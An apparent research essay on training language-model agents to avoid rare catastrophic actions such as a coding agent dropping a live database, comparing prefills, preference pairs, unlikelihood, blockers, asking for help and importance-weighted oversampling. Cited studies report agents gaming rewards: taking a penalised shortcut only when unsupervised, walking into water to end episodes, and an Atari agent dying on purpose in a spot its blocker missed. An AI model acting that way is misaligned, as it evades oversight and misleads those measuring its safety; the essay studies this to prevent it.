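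Developers can also encourage variety by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tried this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of small grid worlds that earlier researchers had designed to study AI safety. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO.

In one environment, the shortest path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The agents learned to take the shortcut. Prompting them to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move delayed this but did not prevent it. Showing them more of their own history did not prevent it either. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 did not affect the unsafe strategies, and a coefficient of 0.1 made the agents produce incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding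 strategy at once and then stopped looking for a safer one.

In that environment, however, the training reward left out the safety objective. Taking the safe path when no supervisor was present would have earned the agent less, so more exploration could not have taught it to do so. The coding agent's reward penalizes every deletion, so a more relevant environment is one whose reward does measure safety. In it, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters still learned to walk into the water, because this ended the episode and stopped the small penalty for each step. The weaker entropy bonus did not help there either.

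### Asking for good and bad rollouts

Rollouts can also be varied without adding noise to every token. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on successful and failed attempts at tool-calling tasks, with a label in each prompt marking the attempt as high-reward or low-reward. The model learned to produce either kind depending on the label. During GRPO training, each rollout in a group got one of the two labels at random, so most groups contained both good and bad attempts.

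Zhong and colleagues prove that the average variance of the rewards within a group is at least

((G − 1) / G) × m(1 − m) × ε²

where G is the group size, m is the share of rollouts with the high-reward label, and ε is the difference in average reward between the two labels. As long as the labels make a difference, the rewards in a group keep varying. If the coding agent deleted the data in 40% of rollouts with the low-reward label and almost never with the other, and the labels were equally common, the overall rate would be 20%.

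On a test of multi-turn tool use, adding the labels during reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 73.75% to 85% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 46.25% to 48.75%. These percentages correspond to a test of 80 tasks, so the Llama model's gain amounts to two tasks. Without the first stage of fine-tuning on labelled attempts, the labels didn't improve the Llama model and made the Qwen model slightly worse. The variety did not come from extra randomness, since the better Qwen model's entropy fell by about half during training.

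The experiments measured success at tool use, not safety, and the method may work less well against deletion. The first stage would need many examples of deletion and would teach the agent to imitate them. The penalties would then fall mostly on rollouts with the low-reward label. Training might therefore lower the deletion rate under that label but leave it at 1% under the high-reward label, which the developer would always use after release.

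### Comparing the methods

| Method | Realism | Cost | Mismatch with the agent's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored state | High if the snapshot comes from a recent rollout | Storing and restoring the machine and the conversation, but fewer turns to generate | Small, and grows as the snapshot ages |
| Prefilling | Depends on whether the agent would write such a plan | Low for reasoning, higher for actions, which must also change the machine | The prefill may be foreign to the agent, but the continuation is its own |
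| Higher temperature | The situation is real, but many of the errors are slips | Almost no setup, but more wasted rollouts | Affects every token |
| Reward labels | Depends on the examples of failure | An extra round of fine-tuning with many deletions | The agent deletes data because the label asks for it |

Restored states are the best place to start, because the agent got into the situation itself and makes its own choice there. If it still almost never deletes anything, the developer can prefill a short bad plan at the restored state and lengthen it until the deletion rate is between about 10% and 90%. In that range, more than half of groups of eight rollouts are informative. The developer can also raise the temperature for the decision itself, but a higher temperature is a poor setting for a whole rollout.

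The developer should leave some rollouts unforced, as Peng and colleagues did, because the agent can learn not to form the bad plan only if the rollout starts before the plan exists. If half of the dangerous tasks in the running example start with a prefill that raises the deletion rate to 20%, and the other half start without one, each step has about 0.6 informative groups. That is roughly half as many as with a prefill in every dangerous task, but six times as many as with no prefills.

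## Train on catastrophic actions the agent never takes

Restored states and prefills still leave the last step to the agent. If its conditional action rate is one in a million, it may never take that step, and the developer has to get the deletion from another source.

A weaker model may delete the data without prompting, and a capable one may do so if the developer tells it to misbehave. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) used Gemini-3.0-Pro to corrupt safe records of tool use, for example by leaving out an essential call or inventing its contents, and built 18,654 training pairs from the results. Incident logs supply real mistakes, but only a few. The developer can also write the deletion command by hand and run it in a simulator. All of these examples are off-policy, so the agent might never delete data in the same way.

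Records of people at work contain few catastrophes, but they can still show where catastrophes are possible. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* infers people's goals from their behaviour and finds that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. This extra care helps distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. For the coding agent, the signal might be that an engineer checks the database's name twice before dropping a table.

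### Imitating the safe action

The simplest approach is to leave out the deletion and train the agent on what it should have done. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a written example. For a safe action y⁺ in situation x, the loss is −log π(y⁺ | x), and one update raises that action's logit by

η (1 − π(y⁺ | x))

An agent that already chooses the safe action 99.9999% of the time gets an update of 0.000001η, so imitation is as weak here as ordinary reinforcement learning. Imitation is useful only in situations where the agent would otherwise choose a different action.

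### Pairs that differ in one action

A preference pair adds the bad action to the example. Both actions follow the same history x, such as the 40 turns before the agent decides what to do with the live password. The preferred action y⁺ might be to stop and ask the user, and the rejected action y⁻ to drop the tables. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs with the loss

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

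where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the two actions move apart. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. It does not require the preferred action to become more likely in absolute terms.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) showed that the shared history matters, using models that control robots in simulated homes. In one task, the robot had to put a peach on a dirty plate, which was safe only if it wiped the plate first. The researchers took an unsafe attempt, restored the simulator to the step that caused the violation, and had GPT-4o write corrective feedback, which led the model to produce a safer action. They then removed the feedback so that both actions followed the same history.

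| Training | Completed the task | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Imitation of safe attempts | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 65.6% | 0% |
| Pairs that differ at one step | 59.4% | 28.1% |

Pairs of whole attempts differ at many steps, so the safety signal is mixed with unrelated differences. The advantage over imitation is less certain. The percentages fit a test of 32 tasks, in which case the two methods would differ by two tasks. On a variant with distracting objects, they were almost equal, at 35.5% and 34.7%. The untrained model also supplied its own unsafe actions, which the example agent can't do.

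*What Broke & Why* (2026) takes its bad actions from another model. It searches Claude's attempts at web tasks for pairs that reached the same page state, where an automatic checker passed one action and failed the other. It then trains a different agent on these pairs. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) built 1,150 pairs from restorable environments. It computes the loss only on the turns where the two attempts diverge, but judges which turn was better by how each attempt continued to the end. This would help when a deletion's damage becomes visible only later.

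The history also has to include the instructions the agent sees when it runs. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) first built its pairs with a shorter system prompt than the agent had when it ran, and the agent's results got worse. The next version used the same prompt in the pairs and when running the agent.

### Why some updates vanish

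A developer could instead add another model's deletion to a GRPO group of seven good rollouts. With a reward of 0 for the deletion and 1 for each of the others, the deletion's advantage is −2.65, so the group seems informative. But the correct off-policy update includes an importance weight:

update ∝ [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

where μ is the probability under the model that produced the action. If that model always deletes the data and the agent does so one time in a million, the weight is 0.000001. On average this reproduces the on-policy update, which shrinks with the action's probability. The clipping rule removes even this remainder, because it blocks further decreases once the ratio is well below one.

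*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which trains on a teacher model's answers, calls the problem gradient starvation. Its method cancels the small factor only while a token's probability is below about 0.1. That suits good answers, which become more likely during training. A penalized deletion would fall further below 0.1, so this correction would stay on.

A direct penalty on the deletion's likelihood avoids the weight altogether. One version minimizes log π(a | s). Another, called unlikelihood training, minimizes −log(1 − π(a | s)). Although they look similar, they change the deletion's logit very differently:

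log-likelihood penalty: Δz_a = −η (1 − π(a))

unlikelihood: Δz_a = −η π(a)

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the unlikelihood gradient. The table shows the resulting fall in the deletion's logit for a learning rate of 1. The on-policy figures are based on a reward of 1 for keeping the data and 0 for deleting it.

| Method | q = 1% | q = 1 in a million |
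|---|---|---|
| On-policy training, on average | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Log-likelihood penalty | 0.99 | almost 1 |

Unlikelihood also penalizes the wrong tokens most. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that it pushes hardest on the tokens a model is most confident about, which are often punctuation and fixed phrases. In a command that drops a table, the first token may be very unlikely, but the rest are easy to predict once it is written. Training would therefore barely affect the decision to delete but would disrupt the agent's ability to write ordinary database syntax. The log-likelihood penalty pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, so it would affect the decision much more than the syntax.

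DPO behaves like the log-likelihood penalty. The strength of its push is β × σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the difference inside the square brackets of the loss. This strength depends on how far the odds between the two actions have moved from the reference policy's odds, not on the deletion's own probability. With β at 0.1, the push falls to a fifth of its initial strength only after those odds have changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion. DPO can therefore keep suppressing an action long after its probability has become negligible.

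### Where the probability goes

The log-likelihood penalty also changes every other action's logit:

Δz_b = +η π(b), for every action b other than the deletion

Actions that were already likely get the largest increase. Suppose the agent retries the migration 90% of the time, asks the user 5% of the time, makes a backup 5% of the time, and has a one-in-a-million chance of deletion. A single large update that lowers the deletion's logit by 1 raises retrying to 95.5% and lowers the other two safe actions to 2.3% each. The deletion's probability could fall by at most one in a million, yet the agent now asks the user less than half as often.

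*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect. It proved for a simple softmax classifier that a negative update lowers the probability of the penalized output and raises that of whichever other output was most likely. The effect is more severe when the penalized output is already improbable, as off-policy deletions are.

They then trained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During eight epochs of DPO, the log-probability of the model's greedy output, produced by choosing the most likely token at each position, rose from −113 to −63. None of the other kinds of response they tracked became more likely. The greedy output is not necessarily good, so in the database task squeezing could strengthen either a safe habit or a different harmful shortcut.

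In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing also occurs under GRPO, where it narrows the range of solutions that models find. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when several tokens dominate, penalizing one of them moves its probability mainly to the other dominant tokens.

In a preference pair, the push towards the safe action offsets some of the squeezing. If both actions were single tokens and every token had an independent logit, the changes to all other logits would cancel exactly. But real actions contain many tokens and the logits share parameters, so the changes don't cancel completely.

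The consequences can be serious for safety training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In a simpler experiment, they trained a small model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" became more likely. They trace this to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. Subtracting one representation from the other removes what they share, here the negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favour an unintended response. Filtering out such pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

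For the coding agent, the two actions in a pair should therefore share a history but differ clearly. Pairing "ask the user" with "drop every table" is probably better than pairing two deletion scripts that differ in one line.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the preferred and the rejected response before DPO, so that the rejected one was no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting answers beat the ordinary method's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This remedy is unattractive for catastrophic actions because it first teaches the agent to delete data. It may also be unreliable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that the preferred response lost as much probability with the remedy as without it, although unrelated responses lost less.

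Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the penalty when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the DPO loss by

g = σ(α (s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, τ is 0.1 and α is 50. In their 410-million-parameter test model, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of unrelated ones by 27.6. With the gate, preferred responses gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4.

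This gate could fail to reduce the penalty on a deletion command that is already very unlikely. A 20-token command with a total probability of one in a million has a geometric mean probability of about 0.5 per token, so the penalty stays at nearly full strength even though the first token may be extremely unlikely. A developer who uses negative examples should therefore check after training how often the agent asks the user, makes a backup, and correctly drops a scratch database in the matched harmless task.

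### Describing the consequence

A developer can also use text to teach an agent what a command does, without any example of the agent running it. The developer might train on an explanation that dropping the tables destroys the customers' only records, or show the agent the explanation while it writes a safe action, then remove the explanation before training on that action. Lee and colleagues used their critic's feedback in the second way. An explanation can cover many forms of the mistake, but it mainly teaches facts, and an agent can know that a deletion is permanent and still carry it out.

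Training on incident reports that quote the harmful command could also make the agent more likely to write that command itself. Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning a model on the answer to one question also made it more likely to give that answer to other questions. A developer can let the agent read the quoted command but leave the command's tokens out of the loss, so that the agent isn't trained to write it.

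### Blocking the action before it happens

All these methods try to change the policy, but Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, blocked harmful actions while the agent learned. They trained agents to play three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic move with a safe one and penalized the agent for attempting it. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

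The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed in Road Runner after 16 million frames. Dying let the agent replay the easy first level and earn more points, and the agent found that it could die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which the blocker failed to detect. Correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

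Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophic attempts took a little over four hours of human review, at 0.8 seconds per action and one catastrophic attempt in every 166 actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it made such attempts so rarely that collecting another 120 would have taken 110 days. For a coding agent that attempts a catastrophic action in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, collecting 120 examples at one minute of review per rollout would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

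Off-policy deletions can reduce this oversight work, because a blocker can learn from commands that the agent never wrote. One blocker can also protect several agents. The Pong blocker worked on agents with different designs, including one trained to seek out catastrophes. But if the agent never attempts a deletion, the blocker never penalizes it, so the agent's policy learns nothing from the blocker. Robotics researchers have since tried to automate the oversight. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take control and what to do instead, with a person as a backup.

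### Asking for help

An agent could also stop and ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this can guarantee safety. In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

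The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, if an agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds T grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many regions where advice about one is no help in the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

The positive theorem adds assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Technically, the class needs either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that do not concentrate too heavily in one place. Both dimensions measure how complicated a class of policies is. The theorem also assumes local generalization:

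| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. The assumption is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking the mentor again. A live database and a scratch one may differ by only one word in a configuration file, so the similarity measure must place them far apart for the assumption to hold.

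Under these conditions, the algorithm learns which policy best matches the mentor's answers and asks the mentor for help when the nearest case with the same recommended action is too far away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its expected regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe an input. Both regret and the share of rounds with a question therefore approach zero. The agent never has to see a catastrophe, but the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, who must almost always be safe.

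The rates are too slow to be practical for a language model. With ten dimensions and a million decisions, the formula for the number of questions gives about 720,000, and the regret factor is still about 0.5. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions can permanently change the situations they meet later.

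### Searching for failures in simulation

An agent training in a sandbox doesn't need to avoid every deletion. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, modeled this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly tries one of K options (here, candidate policies) and observes a payoff. The learner may cause any number of simulated catastrophes while exploring, and then must choose one policy for real use. A policy's payoff is R − C/τ, where R is its reward (at most b), C is its chance of catastrophe and τ is the risk the developer will tolerate.

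If the learner draws tasks at their natural rates, a standard method for finding a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, needs a number of trials proportional to

K (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

A small τ makes this enormous. Taylor's learner instead draws some tasks from a guess D about where catastrophes occur, corrects with importance weights, and caps the penalty at a level just high enough to rule out a dangerous policy. The number of trials is then proportional to

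K (b + a(ε + b))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

which no longer depends on τ. The constant a measures the quality of the guess. If a task accounts for a share F(x) of a policy's catastrophes, D(x) must be at least F(x)/a. With b at 1, ε at 0.1, a at 10 and τ at one in a million, the term in brackets falls from about a million to 12. The actual saving could be smaller, because the bound for the standard method may be too pessimistic.

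The model also assumes that at least one candidate policy is perfectly safe and that the developer knows how often each task occurs in real use. The guess must cover every candidate's failures, which is the hardest condition to meet. If it leaves out one trigger entirely, no finite a is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

### Does an action that never happens need training?

The reader who objected to Christiano's proposal thought a modestly capable agent would already know to avoid catastrophes. If that is true of deletion, negative examples help little and carry the risk that Razin and colleagues found. But zero deletions can also result from too small a sample or from tasks that lacked the trigger.

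Even an accurate measurement of near-zero risk may hold only for the version of the agent that was tested. Saunders and colleagues found that after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. With ordinary settings, it attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes. When they stopped the learning and had it always take its most likely action, it attempted none. They blame forgetting, since an agent that avoids a mistake stops receiving reminders of it. A large pretrained model may be more stable than their small game-playing network, and the developer can check this by measuring the risk at several checkpoints.

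Different tests separate the three explanations for a zero count:

| Explanation | More attempts at the same tasks | Changes to the tasks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is safe | Still no deletions | Still none, even with stronger temptations | Keep the examples as a test and monitor later checkpoints |
| The sample was too small | A few deletions eventually appear | The rate may rise gradually | Restore or prefill dangerous states, then try preference pairs |
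| The trigger was missing | Still no deletions | The rate jumps when the trigger appears | Build tasks around the trigger and use ordinary reinforcement learning |

The developer can test the second explanation without waiting for a deletion by restoring a decision point and measuring the model's probability of producing specific deletion commands there.

Evidence of safety is stronger if the agent could have deleted the data and had a reason to, so the password should work and deletion should make the tests pass. The agent should still drop the tables in a matching task where doing so is harmless. If it passes both tasks across many variations and checkpoints, and recovers when the developer prefills a bad plan, penalizing deletions written by another model is more likely to disrupt its good behaviour than to improve it.

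## Choose the share of high-stakes tasks and decide whether to reweight

A developer with a supply of dangerous tasks must still decide how many to include in each training step. In the running example, 1% of tasks are dangerous, so a step of 128 tasks has about 0.1 informative groups. If 20% are dangerous, each step has about 26 dangerous tasks and 2 informative groups. If restored states or stronger temptations also raise q to 20%, each step has about 21 informative groups.

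A larger share also changes what training optimises. With a share m of dangerous tasks, training maximises

m × (average reward on dangerous tasks) + (1 − m) × (average reward on ordinary tasks)

In normal use, m equals h, which is 1%. If the developer raises m to 20%, dangerous tasks count 20 times as much as in normal use, and ordinary tasks about 0.8 times as much. The developer can accept this change or undo it with importance weights.

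Raising the share of high-stakes tasks helps only up to a point. Once training has lowered q from 1% to 0.1%, even a step made up entirely of these tasks has only about one informative group.

### Weights that restore the original objective

The weights are the same ratios that a tester uses to correct an oversampled test, the natural share of a kind of task divided by its share in the mix:

dangerous tasks: 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05

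ordinary tasks: 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24

The developer multiplies each group's update by its weight. Dangerous tasks then contribute 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 of the total weight and ordinary tasks 0.80 × 1.24 ≈ 0.99, so the average update is the same as without oversampling.

The penalty estimate becomes less noisy, however. For a rare event, the variance that one rollout adds is close to the event's probability times its squared weight:

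natural mix: 0.01 × 0.01 × 1² = 0.0001

20% mix: 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000005

The variance falls by a factor of 20, and the relative error per step falls from about 300% to 70%. The share of steps with no informative group falls from 91% to about 14%. But the estimate for ordinary tasks has 24% more variance, because each step contains fewer of them. The calculation assumes that the extra dangerous tasks are new, not repeats. The run would draw 12,800 of them, and if the developer has only 640, the agent sees each one 20 times.

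Reweighting leaves the average push against deletion unchanged. Two informative groups weighted 0.05 each count as much as an average of 0.1 groups weighted 1. But the agent gets many small corrections instead of an occasional large one, which may let the developer use a higher learning rate.

The developer can also choose a weight between 0.05 and 1. For example, if dangerous tasks are sampled 20% of the time but should count for 5% of the objective, they would get a weight of 0.25 and the other tasks would get 1.19. The developer can then use the share to control the noise and the weight to control how much dangerous tasks count.

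| Share of dangerous tasks | Weight on each | Informative groups per step | Average push against deletion | Relative error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | about 300% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 70% |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 20 | 70% |

Under GRPO, the developer has to apply the weight to the advantage, not the reward. If the developer multiplies all eight rewards in a group by 0.05, their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages don't change.

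### How far to raise the share

With weights in place, the share that minimises the variance of the whole update is

m = h σ_d / (h σ_d + (1 − h) σ_o)

where σ_d and σ_o are the typical (root-mean-square) sizes of the update from a dangerous task and an ordinary one. A developer should therefore oversample dangerous tasks to the extent that they produce larger updates.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) learns the share during training. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the simulator's settings to reduce the variance of the policy's updates, and it uses importance weights to correct for the adjustment. In one test, a simulated car had to drive out of a valley. By default, the landscape shifted in 1% of episodes, which changed when the car should go forwards or backwards, and all penalties in those episodes were 1,000 times larger. The method learned to sample these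 episodes about 80% of the time in one version of the test and 90% in another. If updates grow in proportion to penalties, the formula above gives a share of 91%.

In the first version, ordinary training barely improved the average penalty. It learned to handle normal episodes, but these contributed very little to the total. Ciosek and Whiteson's method learned normal episodes more slowly and rare ones much faster.

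*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) describes an earlier method that samples rare events in proportion to their contribution to the expected reward. It assumes that the developer knows the true rate of these events and can change it in the simulator. One experiment simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where a broken link could cause large losses. The probability that at least one link failed on a given day was about 0.9%, and the method raised this to 15.5%, which implies a weight of about 0.06 on each failure. The method's estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary sampling converged slowly and with high variance.

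That experiment only estimated how well a fixed policy performs, whereas *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) improves the policy. Its agent decides where to run a mobile user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server, when servers fail 1% of the time. The method keeps the sampling rate for failures away from 0 and 1 so that no weight can become extreme. In a test with nine server locations, the trained agent valued placing the backup on a different server at −15, no backup at −75, and placing the backup on the same server as the service at −81.

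The agents trained with this method had lower average costs than those trained at the natural failure rate. Their costs were also lower during failures, but they had higher backup storage costs in normal times. Oversampling with correct weights can therefore make an agent more cautious in ordinary work. Here the extra caution was worthwhile under the original objective, but the agents trained at the natural failure rate had not learned it.

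In all these experiments, rare events had very large rewards or penalties. GRPO removes most of that difference in size because it divides by each group's standard deviation. If a dangerous task and an ordinary one produce updates of similar size, the formula gives a share of about 1%, which means no oversampling. The reason to use 20% under GRPO is that the developer cares more about the part of the update that penalizes deletion than about noise in the update as a whole.

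The rare events in these experiments also came from the environment, regardless of what the agent did, so they correspond to h. None of the methods makes an agent with a very low q more likely to delete the data once the data is in danger.

### Leaving the weights out

A developer may want dangerous tasks to count for more than their natural share. A penalty of one point, the same as for failing a task, understates the loss of a customer's database. Counting each dangerous task 20 times partly corrects for this. The weights also depend on the value of h in real use, which may be uncertain. If 10% of customers' tasks turned out to be dangerous, the right weight would be 0.5, ten times the value in the example.

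The effect of reweighting on harmless tasks depends on whether the agent can tell them apart from dangerous ones. Suppose 1% of tasks involve a live database and 19% involve a scratch database that looks the same to the agent. Dropping the tables earns 1 point on a scratch database and −1 on a live one, while stopping to ask the user earns 0.8 on either. In the natural mix, dropping the tables earns an average of 0.9 on these tasks, so it is better than asking. If the developer raises the share of dangerous tasks to 20%, the scratch tasks shrink to about 15% of the mix and dropping the tables earns an average of −0.13, so the agent should always ask on these tasks.

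In real use, this agent would interrupt 19 users unnecessarily for each database it saved. Most developers would accept that, but they might not if the ratio were 10,000 to one.

If the agent can find out which database it is connected to, it can do the right thing in both cases. The best policy is then the same for any mix of tasks, and the share of high-stakes tasks affects only how quickly the agent learns each part. This is a reason to add matched harmless tasks along with the dangerous ones, so that checking the database earns more reward than always asking.

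The two versions of Ciosek and Whiteson's driving test show this difference. In the first, the car had separate inputs for normal and rare episodes and could learn a separate behaviour for each. In the second, it could not observe which kind of episode it was in, so it had to learn one compromise behaviour for both. In the second version too, the method was slower at first than ordinary training on the normal episodes, but it soon caught up because the two kinds of episode were similar enough that what the car learned in one helped in the other. A language model's shared parameters could help in the same way, or they could make the model too cautious on ordinary tasks.

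The share of harmful tasks varies widely across published training sets for language models. Peng and colleagues used 20%, and training did not make their models less helpful. Loye and colleagues used 85%, and training made their models slightly worse at ordinary tool use. The tasks, models and rewards also differed, so we cannot tell from these results what effect the share had.

### Ratios that multiply at every token

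A change in the task mix needs only one ratio per task, however long the rollout is. If the developer instead raises the temperature for the whole rollout, every token has a different probability from the one the agent would normally give it. The rollout's weight is the product of all these ratios:

w = [π(token 1) / μ(token 1)] × [π(token 2) / μ(token 2)] × … × [π(token T) / μ(token T)]

where π is the agent's normal probability for each token given the text before it, and μ is the probability at the higher temperature. Suppose a rollout contains 200 predictable tokens, each with a ratio of 1.05. Its weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A rollout with a few unlikely tokens can have a weight close to zero.

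The ratios can cause trouble even when some are above one and others are below. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 1,000 rollouts of 200 tokens provide about as much information as 610 unweighted ones. With 2,000 tokens per rollout, they provide only about as much as seven. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) notes that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and gives this as the reason most tests of self-driving cars that use the method cover only short scenes with few other vehicles.

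Prefilled plans are also hard to reweight. An agent that gives each token of a 20-token plan a probability of about one half would write that exact plan about one time in a million. One in a million would then be the correct weight, but it would remove the lesson the prefill was meant to teach. The agent might still form some version of the plan in 5% of dangerous situations, but the developer can't tell this from the probability of one wording. So a developer who uses prefills has little choice but to leave out the weight and accept a different objective. Restored states have the same problem unless the developer knows how often ordinary rollouts reach them.

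Weights remain manageable if the developer changes the sampling at only one decision. For example, raising the temperature at a two-way choice so that the probability of deletion goes from 1% to 20% gives deletion a weight of 0.05 and the safe action a weight of 1.24, the same as for the 20% mix.

### Effective sample size and capped weights

The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

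effective N = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective size equals the number of rollouts. In the 20% mix, 1,024 weighted rollouts have an effective size of about 836. If the developer made 99% of tasks dangerous, each ordinary task would need a weight of 99, and the effective size would fall to about 10.

A large effective size does not guarantee a good estimate of a rare event. The natural mix has the full effective size of 1,024, yet its penalty estimate has 20 times the variance of the 20% mix's estimate. Effective size shows when a few samples dominate the rest, but not when events are missing from the sample.

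Suppose 999 rollouts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 17,000. The effective sample size is 1.1, so a single rollout determines almost the entire update. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, and a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size to 926. But the capped rollout then has 1/1,700 of its correct weight, so the average update is wrong even with unlimited data. This bias is most harmful if the rollout contains a deletion in a kind of task that the developer rarely sampled, because the cap removes most of the penalty for that deletion.

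In the formula that Yu and colleagues give, GRPO takes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips each ratio separately without multiplying them together. This prevents weights of 17,000, but it doesn't correct for the earlier tokens, so the agent still trains on the strange histories that a high temperature produces.

Putting a sampling correction into GRPO's ratio can also cancel the penalty, as it does for deletions written by another model. If a raised temperature makes the agent delete the data 20% of the time instead of 1%, the ratio for the deletion is 0.05. This is below a clipping limit of, for example, 0.8, so the penalty produces no update. To avoid this, the developer can compute GRPO's ratio from the agent's normal probabilities and apply the 0.05 as a separate weight after clipping.

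### Training only on critical moments

A developer can also reduce the noise by discarding data that contain no information about danger. Liu and Feng divide the data into normal and critical events, and show that dropping the normal events leaves the average update unchanged if the updates from those events average to zero. If the typical size of an update is also the same for both kinds of event, the variance is multiplied by at most the share of data that remains.

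The critical events must include near misses as well as crashes. If the training data contain only crashes, the update includes the penalties for bad driving but not the rewards for avoiding a crash. In the coding example, the developer should keep the rollouts where the agent had the live password and left the data intact. Even a crash recording can have a long uneventful beginning, which Liu and Feng would leave out.

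In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car and rewarded it with 20 points for causing a crash. They used a separate measure of crash risk to select the critical moments and trained the network only on those, which removed 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

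They say this removed about 99.3% of the variance in the updates. That figure follows from Liu and Feng's formula and the share of steps removed, so it depends on the formula's assumption about the size of updates. The difference between the two networks is stronger evidence. But the networks learned to create danger for another car. Feng and colleagues did not use their method to train the self-driving car itself, which they left to future work.

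In a second experiment, they trained the surrounding traffic to test a car more efficiently, which required importance weights. An episode's weight was the product of one ratio per time step, just as a language model's would be the product of one ratio per token. To keep training fast, the network chose only the probability that the most critical car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. All other cars drove normally, so they did not affect the product. On a simulated two-lane road, this method reduced the tests needed to estimate the crash rate from 190 million to 91,000.

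Liu and Feng's main assumption, that updates from non-critical turns average to zero, does not hold for a coding agent's whole reward. Most turns contain no danger, but the agent still learns to write working programs from them. The developer could apply the deletion penalty only to the critical turns and the task reward to the entire rollout. Like restoring a saved state, this would keep the penalty off the harmless turns before a deletion.

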